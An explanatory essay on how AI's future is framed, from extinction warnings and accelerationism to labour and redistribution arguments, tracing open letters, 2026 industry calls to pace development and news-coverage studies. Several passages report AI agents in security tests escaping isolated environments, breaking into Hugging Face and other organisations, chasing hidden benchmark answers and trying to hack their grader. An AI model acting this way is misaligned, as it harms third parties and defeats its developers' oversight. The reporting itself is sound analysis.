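# How AI's future is framed: extinction warnings, visions of human augmentation, and their effect on policy

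## What a framing is, and the main framings of AI's future

People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what it will do and which of its possible effects deserves attention first. Some researchers and campaigners are most concerned about human extinction. Company founders and investors often write about cured diseases and material abundance, critics of the industry write about surveillance and biased software already in use, and many economists ask what will happen to jobs and wages. Each of these is a framing, which means it stresses some aspects of an issue so that a particular problem, cause and remedy stand out. A government that sees AI mainly as a threat to human survival has reason to write different laws from one that sees it mainly as a source of growth.

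### Entman's definition

The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selecting certain parts of a situation and making them salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. To frame an issue fully is to define a problem, diagnose its cause, morally judge whoever is responsible, and recommend a remedy. In Entman's example, the cold war frame in American news, journalists picked out a foreign civil war as the problem, named communist rebels as its source, condemned them as atheist aggressors and commended American support for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, and many texts omit one or two.

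To show how much selection can matter, Entman cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The expected number of survivors is 200 either way, and 72% of people chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, 22% chose the certain option.

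What a framing leaves out can matter as much as what it emphasizes. Entman observed that before the Gulf War of 1991, American elites debated whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, and news coverage followed that debate. Because the debate didn't include negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, that option won few supporters and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

None of this guarantees an effect on any given reader, because readers bring frames of their own. For example, Sergio, an AI professional interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), described switching off completely at "catastrophic" or any other big-sounding word.

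### One break-in, several tellings

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks on its own) had broken into another company during a test. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can exploit known software flaws, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The agent found an unexpected way out of a supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the benchmark's hidden answers. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, but found no evidence of changes to its public models.

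The Australian Science Media Centre collected reactions from 28 experts in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026). The experts had much the same facts but interpreted them very differently.

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, saw the break-in as an early sign of lost control and a failure of alignment, the effort to get a model to do what its developers intend. Noetel traced the failure to the way companies train such models, a problem nobody yet knows how to fix, and expected smarter models to learn to hide what they had done. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in Scientific American that whoever builds AI has a moral duty to be able to contain it. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went furthest, telling DLN News (2026) that people should take the event as a warning not to make the models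 smarter, and that this would probably need global collaboration.

Other experts framed the incident as negligence by OpenAI. Jacqueline Boaks, an ethicist at Curtin University, objected to the company's statement that an autonomous agent had driven the incident "end to end", because it played down OpenAI's control over its own model. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney said that talk of a "rogue" AI turned an organisational failure into science fiction and was also good marketing. Vanessa Teague, a cybersecurity specialist, noted that OpenAI had offered no apology or damages. In a post quoted by The National (2026), the security expert Marcus Hutchins remarked that a person who had committed the same felony would have had lawyers write the press release. Under this framing, the remedies are mandatory incident reporting, independent oversight and legal liability. Australia's prime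 minister also focused on the company's conduct in September, after OpenAI revealed that its agents had got into a Medicare data portal. He complained about how late the company had disclosed it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

A calmer group described the event as an engineering fault with a known fix. David Parry, a computer scientist at Murdoch University, compared the agent to a robot vacuum cleaner spreading dog mess across the kitchen floor. He thought the remedy was "pretty clear" and warned against punishing people who report such events. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne recommended isolation software with mathematically proven guarantees. There is less blame in this framing than in the others, since testing of this sort is routine and, in this view, the fault lay in the container.

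Hardly anyone framed the break-in as a labour issue. Sabrina Caldwell, of UNSW Canberra, came closest, arguing that people must specify an agent's task, oversee it while it runs and evaluate the result, and that AI helps productivity only as part of a human-AI team. Her argument can be extended into a full labour framing, in which the problem is unsupervised machine work, the cause is a wish to do without the people who would have supervised it, and the wrong is saving on their labour while strangers bear the risk. The remedy is to design jobs and tools that keep skilled people in charge. This framing fits the break-in only loosely, because OpenAI was measuring what its models could do and there is no sign that it was trying to save on wages.

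Some also used the breach to argue for more AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI argued that models with strong hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Hugging Face had a practical reason to want this, since some frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) had refused its requests to analyse the attack. Its staff instead used a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

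Some facts count against each of these accounts. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards, which is a difficulty for Noetel's account. Parry conceded that experienced experts had failed to predict what the agent would do, which makes it harder to call the fault simple. Blaming one careless firm also became harder when OpenAI's rival Anthropic found that its own models had hacked three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts. The Anthropic case doesn't settle whether the problem lies in the models or in sloppy practice across the industry.

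### Five positions on AI's future

The same four functions help to sort the wider argument.

People who focus on extinction worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. They think companies may build it before anyone knows how to control it. They call this an existential risk because it could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting subjugation to machines. Opponents often call them "doomers", usually with some hostility.

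Others reject predictions of both doom and utopia. Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) point to the harm that AI systems already do to marginalised people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal" technology, expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did.

Advocates of abundance and speed expect AI to bring growth, medical cures and an end to scarcity. The most committed are accelerationists, who believe faster AI development is good and most restraints on it do harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen set out this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023).

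The case for steering AI towards workers rests on a distinction between automation, where a machine does a task that a person did, and augmentation, where a machine makes a person more productive or able to do new tasks. AI complements labour when it raises the value of human work, and substitutes for labour when it replaces that work. Those who want more AI that complements labour believe that developers, employers and governments can choose which sort they build and buy. Workers cannot always easily tell whether a tool augments or automates their work. Anthis and colleagues mention earlier research in which data scientists regarded AutoML, software that automates parts of their work, as augmentation even though it might displace them.

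People who want the gains from AI to be shared are mainly concerned with who will own the machines. They fear that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could make a country richer while the labour share falls. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital.

| Position | Main problem | Main cause | Remedy |
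|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction first | Humanity loses control of superintelligence | A race to build systems that nobody can reliably align | An international halt or strict limits on the most advanced AI |
| Neither doom nor utopia | Present harms, and hype that distracts from them | Concentrated power and careless deployment | Rules for actual uses, accountability, refusal of harmful systems |
| Abundance and speed | Stagnation and forgone progress | Fear and overregulation | Fewer restraints and faster building |
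| Complementing workers | AI that replaces people where it could have helped them | Incentives and design goals that favour automation | Research, taxes and workplace practice that favour augmentation |
| Sharing the gains | Wealth flows to a few owners | Concentrated ownership of AI and capital | Basic income, public wealth funds, taxes on AI profits or robots |

### Why "doom versus optimism" is too coarse

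Newspapers often place these positions on a single line from gloom to hope. In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) instead uses three dimensions: valence (whether a speaker thinks AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast progress, adoption and impact will come). Morris finds four common narratives in American media. Hype and Doom both assume powerful AI that improves quickly, and differ only on whether that is good. Denial is as negative as Doom, but its proponents think the technology is weak and slow to improve. Normalcy is mild in valence and assumes moderate effectiveness and slow change. A single line would group people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone with people who think chatbots are a con, though the two would agree on almost no policy.

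Individuals also move between framings. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both written essays that Morris classifies as Hype, and both signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Common Dreams quotes a 2015 sentence in which Altman combined the two framings, saying that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime.

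People who agree about a danger can still disagree about the remedy. Dominic Meagher, an economist at the Australian National University, called the Hugging Face break-in the closest thing yet to a paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that destroys humanity in order to make paperclips. Soares would probably agree, but he wanted everyone to stop making models smarter, while Meagher wanted Australia to build its own models and expertise. Anthis and colleagues give the starker example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superintelligence would be lethal, yet whom Altman has credited with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. They suggest that listeners shorten long messages, so an investor who is told "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" hears only "superintelligence is coming".

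Morris's scheme also leaves out who should decide and who should profit. Two people could agree on all three of its dimensions (valence, effectiveness and trajectory) and still disagree about basic income, sovereign wealth funds and robot taxes. Morris mentions redistribution only in passing, noting that AI companies and economists have proposed these policies, and sees no sign that the US government has serious near-term plans for any of them.

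The two-sided version persists partly because people talk about AI that way. Anthis and colleagues analysed about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts, and held 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One of the three main debates they identified was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Interviewees who took up moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. The interviewees came from LinkedIn events and do not represent the profession or the public.

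### Sociotechnical imaginaries

A frame may appear in one news article and then disappear. Scholars of science and technology use the term sociotechnical imaginary for a shared picture of the future that lasts and guides present decisions. Sheila Jasanoff, who developed the idea, defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. For example, a government that expects AI to transform the economy may invest on that basis, then find it harder to change course because it needs a return on the money.

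In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) applied the concept to three camps in the AI debate, using one manifesto-like text from each. They chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, for existential risk; Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationism; and DAIR's research philosophy for critical scholarship. They compared the texts on the future each describes, the social order and values behind it, the role of science, and how much power people have to change course.

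MIRI puts survival first and calls for a global "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen casts the entrepreneur as the hero and writes in his manifesto that "everything good is downstream of growth". DAIR's researchers want the communities that technology affects to help direct it, and they consider a decision not to build something a legitimate result. MIRI would therefore give authority to international bodies and technical experts, Andreessen to builders and markets, and DAIR to organised communities.

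Oldenburg and Papyshev mainly criticize all three camps for treating the future as fixed unless their own remedy prevails, which narrows the options that governments consider. They find the same habit in official rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In their view, this threshold rests on the idea that danger grows with computing power and leaves out how people use a system.

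The charge of determinism fits some of the texts better than others. MIRI calls for a halt because it believes governments could bring one about, and predicting what happens if nobody acts is compatible with believing that people can act. DAIR's researchers openly dispute that AI's path is inevitable, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge. Oldenburg and Papyshev also use only one text per camp, which is thin evidence for describing a movement. They chose the camps by how each assesses risk, so no camp is devoted to steering AI towards workers or to sharing its gains, though DAIR's text touches on redistribution. They don't claim to know whether these framings reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other channel, and suggest interviewing the people involved to find out.

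## How human extinction became central to the AI debate

In the 2000s, the people who worried that AI might end humanity were mostly a small circle of philosophers, programmers and bloggers. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI, and Bostrom was writing about superintelligence at Oxford years before any company seemed close to building it. By September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly agreeing that the technology should advance more slowly. Most of the steps in between were books and open letters, and the people behind them asked for quite different things.

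### From a philosophy book to an open letter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the worry a long scholarly treatment. Bostrom argued that a machine far cleverer than people could pursue almost any goal, that it would probably resist correction, and that humanity might get only one chance to set the goal properly. He wanted researchers to solve this control problem before superintelligence arrived, but didn't ask anyone to stop working on AI. Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

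The open letter that Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed in January 2015 was much milder. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised it. The signatories hoped that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and called for research on how to get such benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". They did not mention extinction, and the accompanying research agenda covered unemployment and inequality as well as the control of very capable systems.

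People who disagreed about the danger could all support a request for research. In 2017 FLI again won broad support, for its Asilomar Principles on the development of AI. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* recounts that leaders of AI labs agreed to them. So did some researchers who doubted the existential risk, such as Yann LeCun. Others thought the subject premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

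### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Eight days after GPT-4 appeared, FLI published a second letter. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They worried about extinction, but they also asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the world with propaganda or take over all the jobs.

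The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Musk and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI. The heads of the three leading labs, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not, and no lab paused. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender were among the critics who replied that the letter focused on imagined dangers while companies were already doing harm. Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

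Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, issued a much graver warning but made no demand. Its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to compare the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

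The sentence was deliberately short. The signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said he had not wanted to push a menu of 30 possible interventions. This helps explain why company heads who had stayed away from the pause letter were willing to sign. Their signatures showed that a serious executive could now talk about extinction in public, but the statement committed nobody to anything, so they were little evidence of what any company would give up to prevent it.

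Bender mocked the statement. In a tweet quoted by Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she compared the signatories to people who shout "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from their own conduct, such as taking data and wasting energy. But the theme had already spread widely. TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover that June, as Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* notes, and Will Douglas Heaven wrote an article titled *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*.

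### From a forecast to a call for prohibition

The warnings of 2025 were more detailed and proposed more drastic remedies. In April the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. It has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing and the machines kill almost everyone. In the other, developers slow down long enough to regain control, though a small group of people ends up with immense power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered the scenario as a forecast, and many critics thought its timetable absurdly fast.

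In September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it. They called for an international ban on developing it, with force as a last resort against anyone who broke the ban. The book became a bestseller and divided reviewers.

FLI followed in October with a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". They included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The requirement for public support was new, and it meant that proof of safety would not be enough if the public still did not want the technology.

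### 2026: the companies ask for a slower pace

In a long January essay, Amodei warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", but he also criticised "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI*, 2026).

On 4 June the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote that AI might soon reach recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes their argument that everyone would be better off if developers could "slow or temporarily pause" their most advanced work. They did not propose doing so yet. According to Quartz (2026), they had in mind a mechanism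 under which leading developers and governments would slow down together.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) treated this as a return to the 2023 letter and disputed that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. Six days after the post, Amodei called for governments to have the legal power to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

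OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face did more to change the mood among developers. The agents had also entered a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

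A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country was in a position to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace deliberately. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

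Reported numbers of signatories differ because people kept signing. A copy of the list made on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The letter's page later showed 1,171, and by 2 August the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324.

The signatories' seniority mattered at least as much as their number. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced OpenAI's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

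The text itself doesn't mention extinction, and the signatories' personal comments suggest that their fears varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must slow down a deadly race to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted developers to act with the deliberation that a technology on the scale of electricity deserves. Christian Ryan of Anthropic used the word "existential" about the liberties of the free world.

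### The September essay

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to slow down now.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents, which had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that in 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers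 and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Such an attack would be a catastrophe, but far less severe than human extinction.

Amodei then proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
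- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

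*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all posted their agreement on social media that day. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs set aside years of feuds within nine hours. But agreeing in a post is much weaker than making a commitment, and Anthropic's own immediate promise covered only the first step. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, and by 16 September *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) was reporting a split among technology companies.

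The political scientist Dave Karpf accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to who was proposing the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Amodei's essay gives this objection some support, since he recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage". His first step partly answers the objection, because outside evaluators would make it harder for a company to police itself, but it doesn't settle who should decide how fast AI development should proceed.

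In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and include outside evaluators among their staff. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from entirely taking over its own development, and would govern the pace of the most advanced work in general. He still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. His position is far from that of Yudkowsky, Soares and the signatories of October 2025, who want nobody to build superintelligence until much more is known.

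### What carried the idea to the centre

ChatGPT's release explains much of the timing. Bostrom had set out the main argument eight years earlier, but most people had never used anything that made a highly capable machine seem likely. After the release, journalists had an audience for the subject and eminent people to quote. Heaven's article mentions Hinton, Bengio and the company heads, as well as a California congressman and a former president of Estonia. Hinton was an especially useful messenger because he had helped to invent the technology and had left Google that spring to speak freely about its dangers.

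Donations had sustained work on the subject in the meantime. Musk gave FLI $10 million for safety research in January 2015. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and supported many smaller safety groups, including the Center for AI Safety. Much of this money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members are longtermists, who think protecting the far future is a key moral priority.

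An unfriendly account in Fast Company Middle East suggests that the philosopher William MacAskill needed a marketable danger for his 2022 book on longtermism, one that was neither obvious nor absurd, and that AI fitted. This is a guess about his motive, and his book tour ended before most people had heard of ChatGPT, so the tour can explain only a little of what happened in 2023. Donors' money better explains why organisations were ready to draft a letter and collect signatures within days of a new model's release. It explains much less about why Hinton, who didn't depend on it, changed his mind.

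An executive who says that the company's own product could be catastrophic makes better news than a philosopher who says the same, and seems to be speaking against self-interest. But the warning also advertises how powerful the product is, so every such statement since 2023 has drawn accusations of marketing. Coxon's resignation and the employees' letter are harder to dismiss as marketing, because Coxon gave up a job and many of the letter's signatories do technical work on the systems that worry them.

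Real incidents became important to the debate only in 2026. The signatories of 2023 issued their warning when models could barely act on their own. Three years later, agents had hacked real companies, and the sponsors of American state laws on frontier AI called this a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The incidents are direct evidence that models sometimes pursue a task in ways their developers didn't intend and fail to contain. Concluding that AI could cause human extinction still requires an argument about much more capable systems.

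### How much of the news was about extinction

Counts of news articles, at least up to late 2024, do not support the common criticism that extinction warnings have drawn attention away from everything else. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, for example, says existential risk "gets most of the attention" while other risks are played down.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest count. It covers 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model identified 16,312 that described a negative effect, then sorted the effects into categories, so one article could count under several.

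| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abusive material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Economic risks, which are part of the societal category, appeared in about 25% of these articles, more than three times the share for existential risks. Existential risks appeared in about 3% of all 42,853 articles.

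The model made many sorting errors and scored poorly overall against human coders. However, Allaham and colleagues reported only categories in which it caught at least 70% of the examples people had identified. Even if it missed 30% of the existential articles and wrongly included none, the true share would be only about 10%. Paywalls are a harder problem because they kept many newspapers' articles out of the sample.

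A second study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), covers six countries and uses a different list of risks, for which the model's labels matched those of human coders much more closely. It groups extinction with ordinary malfunctions and other safety failures. Even this broad category appeared in only about 20% of American articles on AI's negative effects, compared with 37% for socioeconomic and environmental risks. Within this category, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about the annihilation of humankind, and left-leaning ones about chatbots whose guardrails break too easily. The global study found a similar but modest difference, with existential risks in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones.

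Smaller studies have found similar results. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examines 74 Swedish articles by academics, business people, campaigners and politicians. It classes 11 as mainly about long-term risk, 31 as about short-term risk and 32 as making no argument about risk. Academics wrote 8 of the 11 articles on long-term risk. After ChatGPT's release, articles on short-term risk increased much more than those on long-term risk.

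Much AI coverage isn't about danger. A review of 30 studies found that coverage mostly evaluated AI positively and framed it in economic terms, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47% of 498 articles as positive, but it looked only at coverage of AI in companies, which would seldom mention extinction.

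These totals can hide short bursts of attention. A University of Nottingham blog post describes a news database search made on 8 June 2023, after an adviser to the British prime minister had said that AI might be able to kill many people within two years. The search found more than 2,000 articles on AI and existential risk. It didn't measure their share of all AI coverage, so it can't show that extinction was the leading theme even then. Together with the magazine covers and the list of famous signatories, though, it suggests that extinction was the most conspicuous part of the AI debate for a few weeks, while jobs, deception and discrimination got more coverage over the whole period. The two large counts end in October 2024, before *AI 2027* and almost two years before the company heads called for a slowdown. Extinction may have had a larger share of the news since then, although the most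 prominent appeals of 2026 were about the pace of development and the loss of control.

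## The case for putting extinction risk first

People who put extinction first disagree about how likely it is. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Hinton has put the chance at 10% to 20% within about thirty years. The psychologist Steven Pinker notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, has given figures between one in five and one in three.

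They can still share an argument, because it works even if the probability is modest:

1. AI may surpass people at nearly all cognitive work soon, perhaps within a few years.
2. Nobody can yet reliably set such a system's goals or check what they are.
3. Competition between companies and between countries discourages caution.
4. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they could never regain it.
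5. A loss that large deserves priority even if its probability is modest.

### Will AI soon surpass people?

In September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying such debates are a spectator sport, but he stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied on 6 October, and Pinker answered at much greater length in November.

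One of Pinker's objections is that people who predict superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power. They place animals, dull humans and clever humans on a single scale, then extend it to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects later models to be better still and sees no good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He reminded Pinker of a 2022 argument about a model that couldn't count the trophies on a table after somebody added one to the two already there. Pinker had doubted that bigger models would overcome such failures, but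 GPT-4 did, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow. Alexander added that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training in either.

The evidence so far favors Alexander, and his argument doesn't require an all-knowing machine. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds. A machine can do mathematics without a laboratory, but to design a pathogen or run a factory, it would have to try things in the physical world. That takes time and gives people a chance to notice. The need for experiments is a reason to expect AI's rise to be slower and more visible, but a much weaker reason to think it won't happen.

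The best evidence that it could come soon is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

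Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this to mean that progress was several months ahead of the timetable in *AI 2027*. He wrote that, by simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away.

The estimate is less firm than that, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Even a firmly established doubling would show only that progress had sped up at one company. It would not establish how far the improvement will go, or that the resulting systems would harm anyone.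 Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise because they expect AI to spread slowly.

### Can anyone set or check an AI's goals?

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers grow a modern AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can work out the AI's goals by inspecting those numbers. An AI may therefore have preferences that match its developers' wishes during training but depart from them later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured humans who liked energy-rich food, yet humans now make calorie-free sweeteners. Bengio has similar worries about AI that acts on its own, and has proposed building systems that explain and predict but pursue no goals.

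Pinker has long mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Participants in a forum thread, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, replied that he had overlooked two standard ideas. The first, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. A machine could then come into conflict with people without any lust for power. This answers Pinker's objection as he put it, but leaves open how strongly any real model would pursue such things.

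People who put extinction risk first can point to OpenAI's 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and to four cases from the same year in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each of the four, a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems during a security test. Its instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their task recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

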